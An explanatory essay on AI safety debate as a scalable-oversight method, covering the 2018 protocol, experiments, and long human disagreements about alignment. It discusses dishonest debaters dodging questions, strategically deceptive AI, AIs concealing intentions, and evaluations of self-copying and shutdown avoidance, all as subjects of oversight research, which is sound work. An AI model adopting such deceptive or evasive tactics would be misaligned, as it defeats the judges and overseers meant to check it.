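# Judge verdicts and debater agreement as the output of AI safety debate

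## What does an AI safety debate produce?

AI safety debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than the people responsible for them. Two AI systems argue about a question, and a judge, either a human or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides which of them wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it mainly as a training method, in which the debaters would learn from the judge's decisions roughly as a chess program learns from won and lost games. Researchers now class debate as a form of "scalable oversight", a term for methods that use limited human judgement to supervise work too large or too difficult for people to check unaided.

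### Why people cannot simply check the work

Irving and colleagues begin by ordering tasks by how hard they are for humans to supervise. A person can demonstrate how to pick up a block, and a machine can imitate the demonstration. A person cannot demonstrate a backflip for a robot with an unfamiliar body, but can still tell a good one from a bad one. In harder tasks, the flaws in an answer are too subtle for a human to find, so neither demonstration nor approval is a reliable way to train the machine. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the company's announcement for general readers, mentions an agent working inside a computer-security environment and another coordinating a large set of industrial robots. A human might be unable to follow or grade what such an agent does.

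In 2018 these were thought experiments. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses a more current case, in which an AI agent carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The instructions are loose, many decisions have several plausible options, and some requirements are implicit, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then writing up the most surprising one. If the agent does this, an expert who reads only the finished paper may see nothing wrong.

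Plans to automate alignment research, in which AI systems would do the research meant to make later AI systems safe, face the same difficulty. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) gives the usual reason for wanting this automation: if AI labour speeds up the building of more capable systems while safety work depends on a small number of comparatively slow humans, the humans will probably run out of time. Carlsmith's intermediate goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), meaning AI labour that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. In an early example of automated alignment research, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI agents had found training methods that raised a model's scores on safety benchmarks while preserving its capabilities, and that the best method outperformed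 ideas from experienced researchers.

Research that aims to raise a benchmark score is fairly easy to grade, because the question is whether the number went up. Carlsmith contrasts it with ordinary science, where people can judge work by experiments and proofs, and with conceptual research, where they can only think hard about whether an argument is right. Some alignment research is conceptual, and he notes that humanity has a much weaker record of reaching consensus in conceptual fields such as philosophy, futurism and some political argument.

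*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) separates "crisp" tasks, on which experts reliably agree about what counts as correct, from "fuzzy" ones, which lack clear criteria. The researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute and include Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 paper. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding which research directions deserve resources. Research on these tasks can go wrong even if no AI is attempting sabotage, because training on human approval leaves behind the errors that human reviewers are worst at noticing. Other sciences can correct such errors through trial and failure, but an overconfident safety assessment could put a dangerous system into use before anyone found the mistake. The plan to automate alignment research therefore needs a better way to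 tell good research from bad than asking a person whether it looks good, and debate is one candidate.

### The 2018 game

The original protocol has five rules.

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which agent wins.
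5. The game is zero-sum: one agent's win is the other's loss, and each agent maximises its own chance of winning.

The judge follows a simple instruction, such as to pick the agent "who said the most useful true thing". Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. The first agent, Alice, suggests Alaska. The second, Bob, suggests Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent resigns because it no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind.

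The debate does not end when the judge feels certain, because a later statement can show that the judge overlooked something. After Bob's opening, the judge might have thought Bali was obviously right if they had forgotten about the passport. After the next statement, Alaska might have seemed just as obvious if they had never heard of expedited passport service.

The debate leaves out most of what could be said about the choice of destination, such as that Bali has nicer beaches, that Alaska is pleasant in summer, or that Hawaii is both warm and in the United States. It follows a single line of argument, and an agent that abandons its line loses. If Alice had answered Bob's "Bali" with "Wait, no... Hawaii!", Bob should have won, because Bali had already beaten Alaska. Irving and colleagues concede that this is unnatural among humans, who learn from each other as they talk, but they are interested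 in fully trained agents, which would have opened with the best available answer. Still, making an agent lose for changing its mind is strange if one thinks of debate as a way for two parties to find the truth together.

The 2018 paper considers rewarding both agents when both are honest, but rejects the idea. Nobody has a definition of honesty to put into the reward in advance, so two agents with a shared interest could agree on a consistent set of lies. The protocol relies on each agent having a motive to expose the other, and on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Neither agent has to lie, though, since both can pick the same answer and compete over who supports it better.

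Later experimenters have mostly assigned debaters their sides instead of letting them choose. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave one debater a true statement to defend and the other a false one. They also required each debater to keep to a consistent line of reasoning, because they feared that models tuned for truthfulness might otherwise drift towards the same position and only word it differently.

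The 2018 paper contains one small experiment, which shows the effect of making debaters commit to a claim. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels, which the programs took turns revealing. When the six pixels were chosen at random, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels and both declared their digits beforehand, the honest debater won 88.9% of games. It won 74.4% when the liar did not have to declare a digit. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, because any wrong guess by the judge then counted as a win for the liar, but being able to change its claim during the game also helps the liar. A digit classifier is also a very different judge from a human reading an argument.

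The judge's decisions serve as rewards during training, so once training is over, the system can state its answer without a debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies debate in this role, as a way to label answers for training, and notes that endorsing a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. The first mistake teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward. Someone who holds a debate about one particular research proposal has a single decision to make, so unsystematic errors can't average out as they might over a large batch of labels.

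### Verdict, convergence, crux, or no answer

The holiday debate could leave the traveller with any of four things.

The traveller might get a verdict that Bob wins, which makes Bali the answer. The judge gives a verdict whether or not the debaters agree, and they cannot agree when their sides are fixed. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its definition of standard debate, in which neither side can concede, so every debate ends in disagreement and the judge has to choose. When Carro and colleagues had ordinary people judge statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, the share of correct judgements rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer, known as consultancy, produced no gain. Even after the debate, the judges were wrong more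 than four times in ten when choosing between two statements. Weaker AI models acting as judges gained little in most settings and sometimes did worse after reading the debate.

A verdict can also be unstable. Irving and colleagues say that further argument should have stopped being persuasive by the final statement, and that experimenters can test this by asking for the judge's opinion during the debate. If every new statement still changes the judge's mind, the winner is probably whoever spoke last. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that even a correct verdict does not control what else the judge picks up from the transcript. For example, two accurate reports can leave a reader with different impressions if they are framed differently.

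Convergence would mean that Alice, having heard about the expedited passport, changes her answer to Bali. The 2018 game gives her no reason to. Jiang and colleagues built a protocol that allows convergence. After each turn, a debater may keep its answer or adopt the other's, and the judge sees the transcript whether or not the debaters agree. They call the outcome a "truth-consensus" if both debaters finish on the correct answer, an "agreement trap" if both finish on the wrong one, and an impasse if they finish on different answers. Experimenters with an answer key can tell a truth-consensus from an agreement trap, but a user without one sees only two capable systems in agreement in both cases.

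A crux is a disputed premise or step that, if settled, would change at least one side's answer. In the traveller's case, it is whether a passport can arrive before the trip. In most accounts of debate, finding the crux is a step toward the verdict. OpenAI described debaters who focus on simpler and simpler factual disputes until one is simple enough to judge, and Li and colleagues gave much the same description eight years later. But the crux has some value even if the judge cannot settle it, since the traveller now knows to ring the passport office. Not every design involves finding a crux. In an agenda by researchers at Anthropic and New York University, quoted in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, the judge weighs the entire transcript. The researchers expected this to be less brittle than basing the verdict on one point, and accepted that some questions would take an extremely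 large amount of resources to resolve, or become impossible to resolve.

A debate can also end without an answer, and the proposals differ on how this should happen. In the 2018 version, a debater can argue that the question is too hard. For example, Alice may argue that Alaska and Bali are too dissimilar to rank. To beat her, Bob has to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets or makes hard to compare. If he can't, Alice wins, and the judge's verdict is that the question is too hard. The instructions have to let this argument win sometimes but not always, because debate would be useless if pleading ignorance always worked. Under the Anthropic and NYU agenda, the judge may instead leave a debate undecided when neither side has made a complete and convincing case. This is meant to protect against obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw is too hard for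 either debater to find. In both versions, a deadlock between the debaters does not by itself mean that there is no answer, because the judge may still easily see which of them is right.

### Multi-agent debate is something else

A large related literature uses the word "debate" for a procedure with no judge. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), several copies of a language model answer a question separately, read one another's answers, and revise, usually for two rounds. The aim is a common answer, and no copy wins or loses. In one example, the copies count the gems in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy first answers 225 and another answers 595, which is correct. After reading the other's working, the mistaken copy changes its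 answer to 560, and a round later to 595.

Du and colleagues found that the copies almost always converged, although nothing in the procedure guarantees it. They also found the models rather "agreeable", perhaps because they were trained on human feedback, and prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. This is reason for some caution about what convergence shows.

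It is also uncertain whether the discussion itself improves accuracy. In arithmetic, Du and colleagues reported 81.8% accuracy for debate and 69.0% for a majority vote among the copies. But Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared the two methods on seven benchmarks with other models and found that voting before any discussion accounted for most of the gains. With five copies of one small model, the vote averaged 76.9%, the best debate format 73.8%, and a single copy 72.1%. Voting can also fail, as He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Minority Sentinel*, because models that learned from similar text tend to make the same mistakes, so the majority can outvote a minority that has the right answer.

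Elasky and colleagues explicitly distinguish the two procedures. The distinction matters because an experiment in which five copies of a model talk and then vote measures how well a group answers questions, but gives no direct evidence on whether a weaker judge can tell which of two stronger debaters is right. Jiang and colleagues' protocol falls somewhere between the two, since its debaters may agree but a weaker judge still gives the final answer.

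### When the experts themselves do not agree

Debate, as its inventors described it, ends in a claim that a human can judge. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debates about alignment research will always reach such a claim. They write that existing protocols assume one person can give a clear and correct judgement on each small piece of the problem, while human experts will probably continue to disagree about some pieces. One example is how much an experiment on a deliberately misbehaving model reveals about whether the next system will scheme. Alignment researchers have argued over such questions for years, mostly without coming to agree. If AIs debate these questions, a judge can still give a verdict, but it might reflect little more than the judge's prior opinion. The AIs might agree where humans did not, either because they reason better or because they are inclined to agree. Or they might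 fail to agree too, in which case the most that anyone should expect may be a clear statement of the crux of their disagreement, or a reasoned admission that nobody can yet know the answer.

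## What do long human debates about alignment show?

Alignment researchers have argued with one another in public, often in writing, for well over a decade. Caspar Oesterheld, who researches game theory and AI, pointed out in a September 2024 comment on the forum LessWrong that we can look at how these humans have done to get an idea of how AIs would fare on the same questions.

He was replying to John Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, uses "delta" for a small difference in belief that leads to most of the other differences between two people's views. He guesses that Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of AI safety debate, thinks it is generally easy to verify a solution to a problem. If that were true, handing alignment research to AIs would make sense. Wentworth puts the chance that Christiano is basically right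 at roughly zero. As evidence, he says that if he picked a chair or a refrigerator in his house at random and researched it in depth, he would usually find it was bad in ways he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Because buyers don't notice these flaws, companies have little reason to fix them. Wentworth expects alignment research done by AIs to be bad in the same unnoticed way.

Oesterheld thought there was a much closer comparison than refrigerators. His argument runs roughly as follows:

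1. Human debate about alignment is the closest thing anyone can observe to AIs debating alignment.
2. Wentworth and Christiano have both watched a lot of that debate, so they presumably have similar views about how hard it is for people in it to reach agreement.
3. People in it seldom do reach agreement, and this is a problem. Oesterheld expected Christiano to concede this, but that was a guess, and Christiano did not reply.
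4. Anyone who is still optimistic about AIs debating alignment must therefore expect superhuman debaters to do better, and by enough.
5. If even this close comparison doesn't settle the matter between the two men, evidence about how companies make computer monitors is unlikely to.

Oesterheld identifies where optimists still need to supply an argument, without claiming that AI debates will fail. The first premise seems right, at least until someone runs AI debates on alignment questions and scores them. The third has a problem, because Oesterheld writes of people's ability to "reach agreement / verify arguments" as if this were one ability. In a protocol with a judge they are two, since the judge may see who is right even when the debaters are deadlocked. Oesterheld also sets aside, in a parenthesis, a possibility that matters a great deal for AI safety debate, which is that Wentworth and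 Christiano agree about how badly the human debate goes but disagree about what follows from it.

### The argument under Wentworth's post

The other replies to Wentworth are a small example of the kind of debate Oesterheld had in mind. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that he and Christiano claim that checking is easier than producing. Wentworth had argued against a different claim, that checking is easy. An unnoticed flaw in a refrigerator is relevant to Shah's claim only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing the flaw.

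Shah added that his case for handing safety research to AIs doesn't depend much on checking anyway. Suppose people have AIs twice as smart as themselves and now have to align AIs four times as smart. If the first AIs are aligned, their help improves the odds. If they aren't, more research by humans alone probably wouldn't have changed much. (This takes for granted that AI progress is fairly gradual and that nobody in the discussion can stop it, as Shah says.)

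Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, rejected Wentworth's account of Christiano entirely. Xu wrote that Christiano hires well because he treats judging whether someone is good at their job as a hard problem. Xu also accused Wentworth of treating "some properties are hard to verify" as if it meant "most important properties are hard to verify". Wentworth answered that one hard-to-verify property is enough if people need it to survive. His first example was whether a system is strategically deceiving its developers.

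Another participant guessed that Xu saw more than a 30% chance of weeding out deceptive AIs by selecting against the kinds of deception people can detect, and that Wentworth saw less than a 5% chance. Xu replied that he also thought the chance was pretty low. He was interested in detecting deception partly because developers who found it could stop and change their training methods. The participant concluded that he and Xu roughly agreed about the odds but disagreed about whether a company would really stop. Their discussion had moved from a general claim about verification to the question of what companies do under pressure, which is a much more useful thing to disagree about. The two still hadn't reached agreement, and neither had Wentworth and Xu.

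One reader of Wentworth's post found it funny that so many smart people disagree about whether questions usually have easily verifiable answers. Another replied that the disagreement was strong evidence that they don't. This is a fair point about questions that broad, but the disagreement is weak evidence about narrower ones, such as whether a short proof is correct, which Shah and Wentworth could presumably both check.

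### From the 2021 conversations to ILIAD

The best-known human debates about alignment took place in September 2021. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and probably the field's most prominent pessimist, held a series of long text conversations with less pessimistic researchers. MIRI published the logs that winter. In the first conversations, on 5–8 and 14 September, he and Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, discussed how difficult alignment is and how abruptly AI capabilities will grow, but they did not reach agreement.

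Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, read along and wrote comments, and he changed his view on one point. Yudkowsky had described an AI that conceals its intentions until it is nearly certain of winning. Tallinn accepted that once an AI reaches that stage, the outcome is practically fixed. He wanted to know how an AI gets from plotting openly to hiding its plots, and asked Yudkowsky and Ngo to debate this in the main conversation. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo would have to disagree with him about it first. Two debaters naturally spend their time where they disagree, which may not be where an onlooker is unsure.

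In the next conversations, Yudkowsky talked to Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, about whether AI would transform the world gradually or in a sudden jump. On 20 and 21 September they discussed Go, where DeepMind's programs had gone from amateur to superhuman strength in a few years. Yudkowsky thought a leap like this should be surprising if Christiano's view were right. Christiano thought the leap was smaller than people remembered, and at first granted that DeepMind was about five years ahead of its nearest competitor.

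Yudkowsky questioned the unit of measurement, so Christiano explained it and redid the calculation. DeepMind rated its best program about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012. Earlier programs had improved by about 200 points a year, so this was sixteen years of progress in about five, or eleven years ahead of schedule. Christiano then subtracted at least two years for extra computing power and some more for inflated ratings, which left seven to nine years. In a later edit he settled on ten years and agreed that this was a lot more than five.

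Debate worked here roughly as its advocates hope. One side challenged a specific claim, the other rechecked the numbers, and the estimate doubled. But the new estimate made no visible difference to the larger dispute. Christiano had predicted that the two of them would probably still disagree deeply about what the facts of the Go case implied, and they did.

They also named their larger disagreement. Yudkowsky suggested that he thought of advanced AI as an innovation, a single thing that somebody builds, and Christiano as an industry that grows. Christiano accepted this. He argued that innovations usually start small and become more like industries before they matter much, and he asked for examples of technologies other than nuclear weapons that had a sudden impact. Yudkowsky offered the Wright brothers' aeroplane, and added that the right graph could make even the atomic bomb look like business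 as usual. Each new example led to the same disagreement, because the general views in dispute also determined how each man interpreted it.

Christiano kept asking Yudkowsky for a prediction that would show AI developing differently from earlier technologies before the end. One reader of Christiano and colleagues summed up the complaint by saying that Yudkowsky should either stop counting Go as evidence for his view or offer bets on similar future events.

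Christiano later discussed a narrower subject with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. Christiano described a setup in which one AI, the planner, proposes plans and another, the supervisor, helps humans evaluate them. Alfour expected the planner to become able to devise plans for disempowering humanity that the supervisor couldn't evaluate. Christiano asked why the planner's abilities would carry over to the real world but the supervisor's wouldn't. Alfour suggested several ways the planner might gain its abilities. Christiano replied that none of them explained why the supervisor wouldn't gain as well, or why the planner would want to kill everyone. Alfour turned out to have misunderstood the setup, in which both AIs receive the same data. The discussion cleared this up but left Christiano's question open.

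In 2026 Yudkowsky debated Geoffrey Irving at the alignment conference ILIAD, and the two still disagreed afterwards.

### Eight weeks of structured disagreement

These were arguably just conversations, with no plan for resolving anything. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has twice tried something more organised.

In a 2022 tournament, specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with unusually good records of prediction, explained their estimates of various threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Participants had four months and incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views.

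Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the case for worrying about AI. The institute therefore ran a second project in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would change their minds. The researchers recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The researchers moderated about 35 of these calls.

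Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%.

Even this overstates how much the arguments changed the forecasts. Six concerned participants lowered theirs. Three said this was because governments and the public had started to take the risk more seriously, which happened outside the project while it was running. One cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose. Another moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of catastrophe, and the last gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who had made a typing error.

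In a thorough search for cruxes, participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas, from which the researchers chose 33 for quick forecasts and developed four for more careful ones. For each question, they asked each person how likely a "yes" was and what they would then believe about catastrophe. From this they could calculate how far apart two people would be, on average, after learning the answer, weighting each possible answer by its likelihood. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer should shrink the gap by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

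Rosenberg and colleagues found that participants could summarise the opposing arguments well, and that the two sides agreed about more than the headline figures suggest, so their disagreement was not simply stubbornness. Both sides gave about a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance of a severely bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. They disagreed mostly about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

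Different ideas about what counts as evidence were behind this. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the many species that humans have driven to extinction. The two groups also had mostly different cruxes. The concerned group's were about alignment research, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Settling one group's doubts would therefore often not change the other group's views.

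### Disagreeing debaters, disagreeing observers and later events

"People can't resolve these questions by debating them" can mean that the debaters did not agree, that observers did not agree on who was right, or that later events never showed who was right. Long human debates about alignment are therefore not necessarily bad news for AI safety debate.

There is strong evidence that the debaters did not agree, but we can learn little from it about a protocol with a judge, because debaters with assigned sides never agree, however good the judge is.

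Disagreement among observers limits how accurate judges can be on average. Suppose a hundred people read the same debate between two answers, one of which is right, and sixty choose one answer while forty choose the other. Either sixty or forty of them are right, so their average accuracy is at most 60%. If they split evenly, it is exactly 50%. A well-chosen judge could do better, but someone would first have to know how to choose one. Agreement among observers doesn't guarantee accuracy, since they could all be wrong.

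The evidence is thin, but it mostly suggests that observers disagreed about the human debates. In the comments on Wentworth's post, one person agreed far more with Christiano, while others defended Wentworth with examples of their own. A forum moderator had promoted the post as a fairly accurate account of how the two men disagree. Another commenter thought the post was too vague to promote, and the moderator conceded that promoting it might have been a mistake.

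The adversarial collaboration had a similar reception. In the comments on the researchers' summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, one reader said that an argument is probably not good enough if it can't persuade people with excellent forecasting records to put the risk at even 1% or 2%. He was in effect using the superforecasters as judges and accepting their verdict. Another reader thought the concerned side had more to prove, and so needed long theoretical arguments, because it was predicting a break with all precedent. The superforecasters would make odd judges in any case, because the researchers had picked the sceptics partly because they already put the probability of extinction from AI below 1%.

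The people who comment on such debates choose to do so, and most already have a view. It would be more useful to know how a neutral reader's opinion changes over the course of a debate. Tallinn's comments in the 2021 conversations give some rare evidence of how a reader's opinion changes, but he wasn't neutral either. Carro and colleagues measured such changes properly, but for statements about obscure technical developments, where they knew the answers.

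That leaves later events, which might eventually show who was right, whatever anybody thought at the time. The dispute over Cotra's "biological anchors" forecast shows how much can remain unsettled. In 2020 Cotra estimated when AI would transform the world. She compared the computation needed to train such a system with quantities from biology, such as the computation a human brain performs while growing up. Her median date was around 2050. In late 2021 Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach, arguing that an artificial system need not use computation in anything like the way a brain does. Defenders of the approach replied that the report was meant to put rough bounds on the date. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040.

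The date is still open. Suppose, though, that transformative AI arrives in 2030. Yudkowsky could then say that the method missed by twenty years. A defender could say that the forecast was always a wide spread of dates with some weight on 2030, and that Yudkowsky's criticism hadn't supplied a better one. Events would have settled when it happened without settling whether the method was any good. (Yudkowsky has since used Open Philanthropy's handling of the report as an example of evaluators failing, which is persuasive only to someone who already thinks he won the argument.)

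Narrower predictions do get settled. Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found that they disagreed about whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the probability at about 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-level scores in July 2025. Participants in the 2022 tournament did worse, as superforecasters expected an AI gold medal in 2035 and experts expected one in 2030. Yudkowsky deserves some credit, but his probability was only about twice Christiano's, so the result is weak evidence for his view of how AI will develop over Christiano's.

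Sometimes even hindsight doesn't show whether work was done well. In the discussion under his post, Wentworth imagines a hundred workers who each build one part of an expensive product that can be launched only once. The product fails, and the person who built the backup yellow connector has no idea whether he did his job correctly. Finding out would be a large project of its own. A research strategy could be just as hard to assess if it was one of many things going on before a disaster or a success.

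### What was missing from the human debates

The human debates also lacked most of the features that are supposed to make AI safety debate work. None had an appointed judge. If Tallinn had been the judge, Yudkowsky and Ngo would have had a reason to argue about the step he was unsure of, even if they agreed about it.

The debaters also had no training. Yudkowsky and Christiano had years of practice, but no judge told them after each argument whether it had worked. This kind of training might make debaters clearer or only more persuasive, and we can't learn which from human debates.

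The third missing element was a rule that forced the debaters to narrow their dispute. On 21 September 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed Go ratings, the Wright brothers, the atomic bomb, bioengineering, GPT-3 and driverless cars in less than four hours. The 2018 rule against abandoning a line of argument might not have helped, because narrowing a dispute is useful only if it leads to a crux. In the Go exchange, the two followed one claim down to a number that turned out not to matter much to either of them.

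The adversarial collaboration is harder to explain away, because its purpose was to find cruxes. But its participants were looking for events by 2030 that would change their minds, whereas a debate judge needs a step in the argument that can be checked now. The researchers didn't test whether the disagreement contained such steps. Participants differed over how much to trust long theoretical arguments, which suggests that part of the disagreement contained none. Whether AI debaters would get stuck on the same points depends on what causes such differences.

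The debates people hear about may also not be typical, since researchers who settle a disagreement quickly in private don't publish a transcript. The 2021 conversations attracted attention because the participants were well known and disagreed widely, and the Forecasting Research Institute chose its participants for disagreeing strongly. Results from a wider sample are less gloomy. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scientists who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, which asked whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% said that someone had, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers classed as complicated. Some in this last group said they had learned under which conditions each side's theory held. These are the scientists' own accounts, and people who agree to work with an opponent may be more open-minded than most.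 They could also run an experiment together when they got stuck, whereas Yudkowsky and Christiano could not run one to settle their disagreement about the arrival of superhuman AI.

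## Why can a judge decide without the debaters agreeing?

A judge can decide a debate without the debaters agreeing because the judge only has to settle one small claim, provided the rules make the outcome depend on that claim. The judge doesn't have to persuade the loser or understand the whole question. An ordinary argument about alignment, by contrast, ends when someone changes their mind or everyone is too tired to continue.

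### Adding eight numbers

Suppose a judge wants to know the sum of 3, 7, 2, 9, 4, 6, 1 and 8. The list stands in for something far too long to read, so the judge will look up only one number and do a few small additions. Alice says the sum is 40, and Bob says it is 43.

The rules make each debater split the list in half and give a sum for each half. Both say that the first four numbers add up to 21. Alice says the last four add up to 19, and Bob says 22. They disagree only about the last four, so they split those, and then split again.

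| Numbers in dispute | Alice's sum | Bob's sum |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, 2, 9, 4, 6, 1, 8 | 40 | 43 |
| 4, 6, 1, 8 | 19 | 22 |
| 1, 8 | 9 | 12 |
| 8 | 8 | 11 |

After three splits, Alice and Bob disagree about a single number. The judge looks it up, finds an 8, and declares Alice the winner, accepting her answer to the original question without adding up the list. Bob doesn't need to agree, and the verdict holds even if he still says the sum is 43.

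Bob can't hide the extra 3 in his total. If he had accepted both of Alice's half-sums, they would have added up to 40 instead of his 43, which the judge can check. If he had spread the error across both halves by claiming 22 and 21, Alice could have attacked either one. He could also have refused to break down his total, but that would leave the judge with only two totals to compare, so the rules have to count a refusal as a loss. The method also works for long lists, since twenty splits are enough for a million numbers.

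Bob has no reason to concede. The rewards are zero-sum, so conceding guarantees Alice the win, while holding out leaves him some chance that the judge will misread the list. (A debater in the 2018 game may resign, but that only brings forward a loss it already expects.) An honest debater and a dishonest one would both hold out, so the judge can't infer who is right from the fact that they still disagree at the end.

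The judge does rely on agreement for one claim, that the first four numbers add up to 21. Nobody checked this, and the judge accepted it because Bob would have benefited from exposing a mistake there and didn't try to. Suppose both debaters had wrongly added them up to 22. Alice would then have said 41 and Bob 44, the debate would have ended at the same last number, and Alice would have won with a wrong answer. Looking up the 8 proves that Bob is wrong, but it is evidence that Alice is right only if Bob would have caught any mistake she made elsewhere.

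### The 2018 theorem

Irving and colleagues used the same kind of halving to count the prime numbers in a range. Checking whether one number is prime is quick, but the range can contain far too many numbers to check. Alice states how many primes there are in the whole range and how many are in its lower half. Bob says which half she has miscounted, Alice splits that half, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime.

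They also proved a much more general result by replacing the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a program can answer only fairly easy questions, but if someone gives it an answer with a proof, it can also check solutions it could never have found.

With two debaters, the judge can decide harder questions. Alice makes a statement x, Bob replies with y, and the program H takes the question q and both statements and outputs yes or no. Alice wins if there is some x for which H(q, x, y) is yes whatever y Bob chooses. Each further turn adds another "there is a statement" or "for every reply" to this condition. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play gives the right answer to every question in PSPACE,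 the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is whether a given player wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both sides play perfectly.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions. Debaters would need practically unlimited computing power to play optimally on the hardest of these questions. The judge is a program that applies its rule without error, whereas a real judge may err even at the last step. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real AI systems to answer everything in PSPACE. They hope, more modestly, that the judge's limits need not limit what the debaters can show. The proof does not require the loser to agree with the verdict, just as a novice can count the score at the end of a game of Go even if the loser still thinks he should have won.

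### Where agreement can still appear

The 2018 rules let both debaters give the same opening answer, and with enough training they might usually do so. Suppose a question has one best answer, and the judge can recognise it as the best once a debater proposes it. A debater who opens with anything else gives its opponent an easy win, so both should learn to open with the best answer. Irving and colleagues hope this happens at a Nash equilibrium, where neither debater could do better by changing only its own strategy. In the sum example, both debaters would say 40, and there would be no disagreement to narrow down.

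This agreement differs from convergence because neither debater has persuaded the other. Each has learned from earlier verdicts which answers win, so their agreement is only as reliable as those verdicts. A judge who kept misreading the 8 as an 11 would teach both debaters to answer 43. If the debaters are two copies of one model, they may agree even before any training.

Experimenters who assign the sides rule out this kind of agreement. They do it to guarantee a disagreement and to know in advance which debater should win. Assigning sides is more awkward for someone with a real question, who has to supply two candidate answers that could both be wrong.

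### Making people stick to the point

Narrowing is easy with a list of numbers. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how researchers at OpenAI tried it with people in late 2019. Two people who understood a physics puzzle debated it before a judge who didn't, with one honestly defending the correct answer and the other defending a clearly worse one. One puzzle was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The researchers wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the transcript.

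Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to take control of the conversation. The researchers therefore wrote rules that narrowed the debate each round. Each debater made an argument of two to four short claims and could object to the other's argument. The other debater either accepted each objection, which made it part of their own argument, or challenged it. The next round dealt with only one challenged objection, and whoever won the final round won the debate. Under these rules a debater could concede a small point without losing, and sometimes ought to, but nobody had to concede the main question.

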